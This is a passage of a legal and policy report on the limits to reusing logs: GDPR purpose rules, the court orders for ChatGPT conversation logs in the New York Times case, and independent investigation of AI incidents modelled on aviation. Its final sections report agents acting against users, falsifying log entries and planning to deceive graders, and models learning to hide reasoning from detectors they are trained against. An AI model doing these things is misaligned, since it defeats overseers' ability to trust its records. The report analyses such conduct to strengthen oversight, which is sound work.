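4. the possible consequences for those people;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The article sets no weights or threshold for the factors. In *Digi* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice said they reflect the need for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customer records into a test database after a server fault. The court accepted that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose of supplying customers with a service. But Digi kept the copy for about 18 months,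 until an ethical hacker got into it, and the court held that keeping such a copy longer than the tests required breached the storage limit.

Authorities and lawyers disagree about whether an organisation needs a separate legal basis to reuse data for a compatible purpose. Recital 50 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, states that it does not. The 2013 guidance treated compatibility and legal basis as separate requirements, and some lawyers still do. An organisation avoids the dispute if it can also identify a legal basis for the new use.

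Reusing logs for scientific research or statistics is easier, because Article 5 treats these purposes as compatible with the original one if suitable safeguards are in place. A university could rely on this rule to study thousands of logs, but an employer could not use it to decide what to do about one applicant or employee, because statistical results obtained under the rule may not be used to support a decision about a particular person.

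### A complaint about a recruitment tool

Suppose an employer in France uses an AI tool to rank job applications. The tool logs the time, its version, the text of each CV, the score, the recruiter's account, and any change the recruiter makes to the ranking. The employer has told applicants and staff that it keeps these logs to find and correct faults in the tool. An applicant with an Algerian name then complains that the tool ranked her below less qualified people with French names. While looking into this, a manager notices that one recruiter approved 300 rankings, each within a few seconds, and wants to discipline the recruiter for carelessness.

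| Factor | Testing the tool for discrimination | Disciplining the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Close, since a biased score is a fault | Weak, since the stated purpose was to correct software |
| Context | Applicants sent CVs expecting fair consideration | The employer has power over her and told her the logs were for faults |
| Nature of the data | Full CVs, and possibly ethnic origin | A detailed record of her working day |
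| Consequences | Small for most applicants, and helpful to any whom the tool wrongly rejected | She could lose her job |
| Safeguards | Codes in place of names, few readers, early deletion | Codes are little use, because the employer must identify her |
| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible |

The first result depends on how the employer tests the tool. The employer needs more than the complainant's record, because one score can't show a pattern. It could estimate every applicant's ethnic origin and compare scores, but this would create sensitive data about thousands of people who have not complained. It could instead take 200 stored applications, swap the names and run the tool again. If the scores fell when Algerian names replaced French ones, the employer would have strong evidence of bias without classifying any real person by origin. The swap would not detect bias that works through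 other details, such as a school or a postcode.

The order of these tests also matters legally. Data on ethnic origin is specially protected, so compatibility alone does not justify using it. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus introduced, allows providers and deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. An employer that had not tried swapping names would struggle to meet that condition. Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data and requires its deletion once the bias is corrected. Those terms suit an engineer repairing the tool better than an outside investigator who may need to check the result a year later. If the dispute becomes a legal claim, the GDPR has a separate exception for sensitive data needed to bring or defend it.

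The second result could change if the log showed the recruiter moving Algerian names down the list herself. Her conduct would then be part of the discrimination that the employer is investigating, and the link between the purposes would be much closer. The employer could probably defend using those entries against her if she could see them and respond, but not going through two years of her records for unrelated lapses.

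The employer could not easily fix the problem by asking for her consent either, because European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse. It could instead announce that it will use future logs to investigate specified kinds of misconduct. Discipline would then be one of the purposes for which it collects the logs, although the monitoring would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Advance notice also mattered in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where an employer had read an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

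Some European law goes further and restricts punishment so that people will report mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's rules on reporting aviation incidents, which require people to report, protect those who do from punishment, and require that identifying details be removed. The AI Act has no comparable protection for the recruiter.

If the applicant sues, a court may want the logs, whatever purpose the employer gave for keeping them. *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023) began as a dispute over a construction bill in Sweden. To check how many hours people had worked, the customer wanted the staff register that the builder kept for tax inspections. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to an order to produce the register. The national court had to weigh the workers' interests and consider whether less data, or data without names, would be enough. The register's original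 purpose did not prevent its use as evidence, but it remained relevant. American courts, by contrast, start from broad rights to disclosure between the parties.

### Whether the two laws fit together

The AI Act and the GDPR fit together fairly well on the purposes for which logs may be used. If Article 12 of the AI Act covers the recruitment tool, one purpose of the tool's logs is to identify risks to fundamental rights. An employer that states this purpose at the start can use the logs to test for discrimination without applying the GDPR's compatibility test, because the testing is not a new use. Disciplining staff is not among Article 12's purposes. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from Article 4a and an article on testing new systems under a regulator's supervision, so the duty to keep logs does not give employers general permission to reuse them.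 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Omnibus is part of a wider package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in that package, separately from the Omnibus.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is a worse fit, because it can end before an applicant discovers discrimination. Suppose a newer tool, covered by the logging rules, ranks an application on 10 January 2029. The minimum ends on 10 July. In October, a former employee tells the applicant that the tool marked down Algerian names. French law generally gives her five years from the discovery of discrimination to claim compensation, but the logs may have been deleted in July.

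Six months is only a minimum, and an employer could argue that a recruitment tool's purpose calls for keeping logs longer. The GDPR lets employers keep data needed to defend legal claims. That is a good reason to keep the records of someone who has complained, but a much weaker reason to keep thousands of full CVs for five years in case someone complains. A reasonable compromise would be to delete names and contact details early and keep the scores, the tool's version and a coded copy of the relevant text for longer. The coded copy would still be personal data if the employer could match the codes to people, so it would need its own deletion date.

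Data protection law can also preserve evidence. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs their data for a legal claim can require an organisation to keep it after the organisation no longer needs it. The applicant could use this right to protect her own entry if she acted before July, and she could ask for a copy. Neither right would preserve the other applicants' entries, which she would need for comparison.

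People disagree most about what the logs must contain. An employer might record the time, the tool's version and the score but leave out the CV, and justify the omission as data minimisation. The log would exist, as the AI Act requires, but nobody could use it to repeat the name test. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, interprets Article 12's duty to identify risks more strictly, as requiring logs that help engineers find the inputs behind unwanted behaviour and trace a model back to its training data. This interpretation fits the article's purpose, since a log that cannot reveal discrimination does little to identify a risk to fundamental rights. But the text does not require a copy of the full input, and a provider could reasonably claim that recording selected features is enough.

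*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even fuller technical logs are insufficient, because many serious failures arise between people and the system, for example when nobody is sure who should check a result. Inputs, outputs and tool calls do not capture this. In the recruitment case, the missing record would show whether the recruiter read the applications or merely approved the ranking. This would greatly help an investigator decide whether the tool or the human check had failed. But it would also document the recruiter's work more closely, and so be more tempting to use against her. Article 12 probably does not require such a record, because its express requirement to identify the people checking results covers only biometric identification.

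Purpose limits also apply to investigating authorities. The AI Office may use the information it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to the Omnibus preamble, information obtained under the AI Act may be used in a case under the EU's separate law on online platforms, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. Unlike the GDPR, which protects individuals, these limits also protect companies.

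Limits on reusing logs could complicate the applicant's discrimination case. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, an equality body can ask the supervising authority for documents it needs for its work, and the authority may have to get them from the employer or provider. If that authority is the AI Office, it is unclear how far the equality body could use the documents to enforce discrimination law. One reading is that sharing them serves the AI Act, because Article 77 is part of it. On a stricter reading, the equality body would have to obtain the same logs again under its own powers, and the employer might have deleted them by then.

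## The court order to produce ChatGPT conversation logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had copied millions of Times articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them for users. Other news publishers brought similar claims, and a federal court in New York handles the cases together. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

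In American civil cases, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial if it is relevant to a claim or defence and the demand is proportionate to the needs of the case. The publishers wanted OpenAI's output logs, which are transcripts of ChatGPT conversations. They needed ordinary users' conversations to show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for those users, because testing it with their own prompts would show only what someone can make it do. OpenAI had stored the conversations to run its service, and the users who wrote them had no part in the lawsuit.

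### The order to stop deleting

Before the dispute, OpenAI deleted conversations when users asked it to. It also had a 30-day retention period for temporary chats and business customers' API outputs, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

The publishers complained about the deletions in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that the deletions were substantial. Judge Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output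 logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI (2025) replied the next day that this would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing, because it still had tens of billions of others. The strength of that argument depends on whether the deleted conversations resemble the rest. Judge Wang questioned this in the *Order* of 16 May, using the example of a hypothetical user who gets past the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the preservation order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they may be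 infringing copyright.

The inference is plausible, but neither judge had evidence of how many users do this. People also delete conversations about their health, their employer or their marriage, and the order required OpenAI to keep those too because of a suspicion about other users. The order applied only to future deletions, so it could not recover anything OpenAI had deleted in the more than 16 months since the Times sued.

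OpenAI had to preserve newly deleted conversations for about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides negotiated, ended this duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. Most of the domains look like news sites. The document does not explain the choice, but the publishers may have suspected these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles. The narrower duty affects far fewer people because it covers only accounts linked to the named domains.

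### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. OpenAI then spent two and a half months removing identifying details from the sample. In October 2025 it proposed instead to run its own search of the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. The publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

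OpenAI (2025) described a search based partly on n-grams, short runs of consecutive words that appear in both an article and a conversation. Its best argument, made in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of 24 November, was that by the publishers' own account between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their allegation of verbatim copying. On those figures, at least 19,998,800 others would go to the publishers' lawyers without helping to prove it.

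But filtering would have left OpenAI to decide what counted as relevant. A word-matching search can find copied sentences but misses close paraphrases, and the publishers would have had no way to look for what it missed. A spot check would not have solved this, because if the search had overlooked ten relevant conversations, a random sample of 10,000 discarded ones would have had about a 0.5% chance of including any of them.

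The discarded conversations were also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Evidence that people use ChatGPT mainly for purposes unrelated to reading the news supports this defence, and only the full range of conversations can show how they use it. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court found that this kind of analysis required the complete sample, including conversations that seemed irrelevant.

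Judge Wang's *Order* of 7 November granted the publishers' request. She did not settle whether OpenAI had promised the whole sample, since she considered production appropriate either way. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why its removal of identifiers and the existing protective order, which restricts access to confidential evidence, were not enough to protect privacy. Producing the sample was also less of a burden than it would have been in August, because OpenAI had done much of the work. She cited a similar California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records.

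OpenAI complained that this short order didn't discuss relevance or proportionality. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it knew of no court "ordering wholesale production of personal information at this scale". Judge Wang refused to reconsider, and Judge Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under this deferential test, the balance Judge Wang struck was permissible, but another judge might have been free to accept OpenAI's filter.

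Judge Stein also gave weight to users having "voluntarily submitted" their conversations to OpenAI, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. This argument is weaker for the people users write about, because someone who pastes in a sister's medical letter is volunteering her information as well as their own.

### What the safeguards do

The sample, the removal of identifiers and the protective order each reduce a different risk. Sampling lowers the chance that anyone in the case reads a particular conversation. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million would include one in every thousand. But a heavy user with 1,000 conversations would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of having at least one in the sample.

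Removing identifiers makes it harder to tell who wrote a conversation. Software can find most email addresses, phone numbers and names because they have recognisable forms, but it is much worse at removing identifying details from a story. Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only vet in Millbrook, and my business partner has started drinking again since he lost the race for mayor." Even without the place name, someone from the town could recognise both people from the profession, the partnership and the election, and the partner may never have used ChatGPT. A long conversation can add a child's illness, a court date and a distinctive way of writing, and a passage pasted from a public web page can identify its author. Deleting every such detail would remove much of what the user and ChatGPT discussed.

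OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (10 December 2025) cites the law professor Paul Ohm on the failures of anonymisation. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) says that nobody asked or notified the users. Without notice, a user cannot object that a particular conversation is easy to recognise. The article describes the users as 20 million people, but the order covers 20 million conversations, probably from fewer people.

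The protective order matters most when the removal of identifiers fails, because the court can punish a lawyer who recognises someone and then tells anyone or uses the information outside the case. The publishers' lawyers and experts also examined output material in a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment. OpenAI had first proposed this kind of environment for its training data, which they could inspect on OpenAI's laptops in one room in San Francisco. These restrictions protect users better than redaction alone, but they depend on everyone with access following them.

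Redaction can also damage the evidence, because news articles are full of names. If software turns "Mayor Jane Smith told the Daily News" into "Mayor [name] told the [organisation]", a search for the original wording will miss it. The publishers complained that OpenAI's extensive redactions had made the logs "unusable". Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises filings that describe billions of redactions, including redacted names of news outlets and journalists. One remedy would be to run the publishers' articles through the same redaction software before comparing them with the conversations.

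### What 20 million conversations can measure

Suppose that ChatGPT reproduces a publisher's text once in every million conversations. A random sample of 20 million should then contain about 20 cases, and usually between 12 and 29. If an expert with a perfect search found none, the true rate could still be above zero. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate, r, at which the chance of finding none is only 5%:

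e^(−20,000,000 × r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / 20,000,000

That is 0.15 per million. The same calculation shows why the publishers needed such a large sample.

| Random sample | Expected cases at one per million | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 300 per million |
| 5 million, as in the Anthropic case | 5 | 0.7% | 0.6 per million |
| 20 million, as OpenAI offered | 20 | About 2 in a billion | 0.15 per million |
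| 120 million, as the publishers first asked | 120 | Effectively zero | 0.025 per million |

OpenAI had based its earlier sampling proposals on Cochran's formula, which gives the sample size, n, needed to estimate a proportion, p, to within a margin of error, e:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If a behaviour occurs in half of all conversations, a sample of 9,604 is enough to estimate its frequency to within one percentage point. That margin is useless for a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. For such a rare behaviour, the margin is about 0.44 per million with 20 million conversations and 0.18 per million with 120 million. Exposing six times as many conversations would therefore make the estimate only about two and a half times as precise, which supports the compromise on 20 million.

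The actual result was close to this example. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's September motion for judgment without a trial, reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' works in the 20 million conversations. That is 1.2 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.8.

Both sides can use this figure. The chance that a given conversation contains copied text is tiny, as OpenAI argues. But at that rate, 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 reproductions (interval roughly 15,000 to 36,000). Many might be short, since the longest verbatim passages the motion mentions are 29 and 43 words.

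OpenAI's expert also prompted the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. On its own, this is weak evidence of how rare copying is in ordinary use. Even if every output counted as an independent trial, the upper limit on the copying rate would be 44 per million, about 37 times the rate in the real conversations. Some of the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to force the models to reproduce articles. OpenAI says they obtained parts of less than 2.6% of the works they tested for. These experiments measure what the models can reproduce under pressure rather than how often users received copied text, which the logs measure.

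OpenAI says the publishers' own analyses of conversations found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The highest rate, from the expert for the Times and the Daily News group, would equal 22 cases in 20 million conversations, almost the same as OpenAI's count. The lowest, from The Intercept's expert, would equal 0.4 of a conversation in 20 million, so it must come from a larger set of conversations or a different way of counting. The percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

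A count of verbatim copying also leaves out some of what the publishers allege. ChatGPT can fetch a current article from the web and closely paraphrase it without repeating a long run of words. The publishers argue that the logs would show "substantial and systematic" use of their articles in this way, and the 24 reproductions neither confirm nor refute that. OpenAI treats browsing as a separate issue from training.

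The rate may also have changed over time. On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Suppose that ChatGPT copied text ten times per million conversations before the filter and 0.1 times per million afterwards, and that a tenth of the sample predates it. The sample would contain about 22 cases, 20 of them from the older conversations, and the average of 1.1 per million would not be accurate for either period.

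The March order also shows that the agreed sample did not cap the number of conversations demanded. If the two sets don't overlap, they total 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million the publishers originally wanted.

### Both sides change their minds about the sample

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, which had resisted handing over the sample, was relying on it to show that copying was rare. On 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026), who had sought the sample, asked the court to bar OpenAI from using it for any purpose.

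The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, continued deleting after the preservation order, and replaced millions of the logs the publishers had chosen for the sample. They also accuse it of misleading the court about the burden of searching its logs. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no system for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. In April 2026, the publishers say, he admitted under oath that OpenAI had searched for their content before the first lawsuit. CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI* quotes the filing as saying there were "multiple searches".

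Redactions hide most of this testimony, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had searched billions of conversations or a small test set. Only a large search would clearly contradict the earlier statement. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies both misrepresenting its ability to search and violating a preservation order.

The publishers want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. Their best argument is that OpenAI should not benefit from gaps it created. But under the federal rules, a court can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party only if that party destroyed them to deprive its opponent of evidence. Routine deletion at users' request is poor evidence of that intention, though deletion after a court had forbidden it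 would be much stronger.

OpenAI can answer that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's expert miscounted. However, if they all searched the same sample, they would all have missed whatever it left out, and the statistical limits above account only for chance, not biased selection. Suppose that users had deleted a tenth of all conversations and that copied text was ten times as common in those. If the rate in the retained conversations was 1.2 per million, the overall rate would be about 2.3 per million. If users had deleted only 1%, with the same tenfold difference, the overall rate would be about 1.3 per million. Similarly, the substituted logs would not bias the estimate if they replaced logs affected by random technical faults, but they could lower it if they replaced logs that users had deleted.

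The court had apparently not barred the sample by late October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a 23 October brief in which OpenAI again cites the 24 reproductions. The publishers' own motion for judgment covers only training, so it depends less on the logs. They count 10.8 million articles taken, which PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* notes is a figure for the models' input rather than their output. Judge Stein had not ruled on the motions by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

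An expert could test whether deleted conversations differ from retained ones. The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to keep most of the non-European conversations it set aside between May and September of that year, so the expert could search a random sample of them in the same way and compare the rates. Because the event is so rare, the sample would need to contain millions of conversations. OpenAI would have deleted all of them without the court's order, many because their users had asked it to.

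## What limits on purpose and scope should apply

The publishers' lawyers read ChatGPT users' conversations under limits that a court had set and could enforce. When a company suspects one of its own models of misconduct, it usually sets the limits itself, deciding which records to open, which questions to ask and how much to publish. Too narrow a search may leave the cause of the incident unfixed, while too broad a search exposes people who did nothing wrong and may lead companies to record less in future.

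### The case for broad access

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In May, METR had used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

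METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether copies of a model worked together. It also wants to know whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the conduct. Investigators can't answer those last two questions from logs of the incident, so METR asks for much more than logs, and each kind of access raises a different objection.

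| Access METR asks for | What it could establish | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Whether the conduct recurs or gets worse | A dangerous model stays in use |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What the agent did, and in what order | Transcripts may contain users' private text |
| Interviews with staff | What people knew and decided | Staff may fear blame |
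| Automated searches of training data | How often similar conduct occurred in training | Training methods are trade secrets |
| Retraining with some data removed | Whether that data caused the conduct | High cost, and trade secrets again |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests doing narrower ones first so that the public gets basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind, and OpenAI set its terms.

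Other critics argue that investigators should not need an invitation at all. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a US agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. Under their proposal, an investigation would open only after a clear trigger and cover only that incident. The law could protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority to avoid duplicate inquiries.

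Duplicate inquiries are already a problem. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Their main concern is that investigators will concentrate on a "rogue" model and neglect the environment in which it ran and management's decisions, which they argue would risk building the company's defence.

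This criticism partly applies to METR's questions, since most of them concern the model. After the alarm in June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and an inquiry limited to the agents' conduct would not examine that advice. But when an investigation also covers employees' decisions, employees have more reason to worry about what they write down.

The companies have offered more access since the summer but have kept control of it. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors access like an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the terms OpenAI announced in November for four organisations are narrower. Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security,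 intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed in October. Some of these restrictions may be necessary, but a company that can invoke them without outside review can also use them to avoid embarrassment.

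### What narrower access protects

The dispute over trade secrets is clearest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks METR worries about.

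McCandlish may be right about the roadmap, but outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the evidence, and the argument suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Even if he is right, his reasons support limiting publication more than investigation, because METR's researchers did see the material. METR also kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Its report lists the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

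Security is a better reason to limit access itself, since anyone who holds a copy of the records becomes a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But transcripts of hacking agents can contain working attacks and stolen passwords, so their theft would do more damage. Investigators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, as they did at OpenAI, but then they can't check details after they leave.

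Privacy matters much more in some archives than in others. The transcript of a hacking exercise consists mostly of text from the developer and the model. A customer's transcript may contain a medical letter or a dispute with an employer, and removing the names may not hide who the customer is. Searches of customer transcripts may therefore need much tighter limits, even when the reason for searching is equally good.

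Finally, people who expect a log to count against them may record less. A company can stop saving the arguments of tool calls or shorten its retention period, and an engineer can raise a concern by phone instead of in writing. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens at AI companies. Aviation has dealt with the same fear for decades.

### How aviation restricts the use of its recordings

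A large airliner carries two crash-resistant recorders. The cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' conversation, radio calls and other cockpit sounds. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls. Investigators use both after an accident.

Many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. Software searches the data for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep, even if the flight landed safely and nobody reported a problem. American regulations call this flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). It is aviation's version of a retrospective search for near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for near misses in AI.

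The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets worldwide standards in numbered annexes. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the investigation must be separate from legal proceedings that assign blame. Annex 19 covers other safety data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has its own rule for Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), 14 CFR 13.401.

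| Rule | Main records it covers | Use it restricts | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | Cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, investigators' analysis | Anything except accident or incident investigation | A designated authority decides that disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations |
| Annex 19 | Safety data, especially from voluntary reports | Discipline and legal proceedings against the people or organisations involved | Signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or crime; or an authority decides that justice or safety requires release and that the benefits outweigh the harm |
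| 14 CFR 13.401 | Data from FOQA programmes the FAA has approved | FAA enforcement against the airline or its employees | Criminal or deliberate acts |

In return for the American protection, an airline must have a procedure for correcting the problems it finds and must give the FAA combined statistics. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to do this. American programmes usually have a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' union, who can link a flight to its crew. If the software flags a steep approach, the gatekeeper can ask the pilot what happened without telling managers the pilot's name.

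Denmark provides the best-known evidence that protection increases reporting. In 2001 it passed a law giving air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for most incidents they reported. According to Peter Nørbjerg's 2003 account, Danish air traffic control received about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in the first year after it. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the protection from the effect of the new duty. The number of reports also doesn't measure whether flying became safer.

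A dispute at American Airlines suggests that protection from discipline matters by itself. The airline's programme for voluntary reports by pilots lapsed in 2008, after the airline and the pilots' union failed to agree on that protection. The pilots were evidently willing to give up the programme if the protection was too weak, which is reasonable evidence of how they viewed the risk, though it doesn't show how many incidents then went unreported.

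### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aviation protects pilots and controllers from punishment because they may be the only witnesses to a near miss and can choose to keep quiet. An agent's runtime normally writes its log whether or not the agent has misbehaved, so a promise not to punish the agent would not produce more log entries. The promise would have to be made to the people who decide what to log and whether to report an alarm, such as the on-call staff at OpenAI.

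Protecting the company is harder to justify. The American rule shields airlines as well as their employees, but the FAA can inspect an airline and gather evidence in other ways. An AI company's logs may be the only detailed record of an incident. If handing them over prevented a regulator from using them, a company could protect itself by sharing everything. A narrower rule could protect employees who report honest mistakes but keep the company accountable for its safeguards.

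The exception for deliberate acts would also be hard to apply, because it depends on investigators being able to tell whether a pilot made a mistake or acted deliberately. After four kinds of analysis, Anthropic still could not establish what Mythos 5 had believed about its targets. The exception would work better if it applied only to people, such as an employee who knowingly switched off a safeguard.

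Aircraft recorders are also much harder to tamper with than AI logs, and a promise about how investigators will use a log has limited value if the log is false. Regulators specify what aircraft recorders must record, and a pilot cannot normally rewrite the flight data. AI developers choose most of what their systems log, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries. METR argued in October that developers should treat logging and monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month it reported that two researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of attacks on it.

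The aviation rules make a distinction that transfers well to AI logs. Annex 13 lists voice recordings among its protected records but not the raw measurements from the flight data recorder, although it does protect investigators' analysis of those measurements. The closest AI equivalent would be to let investigators use an agent's commands and network requests fairly freely but restrict access to what users typed. Commands may still contain personal details, such as a customer's name, which someone would have to remove or mask. Unlike pilots, who are at work and know about the recorder, someone whose letter a user pasted into a chatbot may not know that a record exists.

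### Using investigation records to train the model

In AI, the limits should also restrict training the model on evidence of its own misconduct. If a search finds 500 transcripts in which a model excused reckless conduct, the developer could penalise that reasoning until it disappears, but the model might learn to stop writing the excuses and continue the conduct. Research that Ezell and colleagues cite found this kind of result when developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating.

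In September 2026, OpenAI's practice was to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models during training. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does.

The Hugging Face transcripts show why candid reasoning is worth protecting. Many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did not seem interested in altering their chain of thought, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators learned about the plans to deceive the grader largely from that reasoning. Crediting OpenAI's training practice for this candour would be a guess, because the agents may simply not have considered that a grader could read their reasoning.

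Training a model against a detector also makes the detector's later results ambiguous. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs and a detector catches 90% of those, so it flags 9% of all runs (ignoring false alarms). The developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged, and the flag rate falls to 0.9%. The model may now misbehave in 1% of runs, with the detector still catching 90% of those, or it may still misbehave in 10% of runs, with the detector now catching only 9% of those. To tell which happened, the developer needs a second test that wasn't used in the training.

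That applies to model internals too. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, plans to use its tools for reading internals to monitor training, correct undesired behaviour and improve alignment. These are useful aims, but if OpenAI trains a model to avoid what a tool detects, that tool becomes less reliable for checking the trained model. Goodfire or OpenAI would have to keep some measurements out of training.

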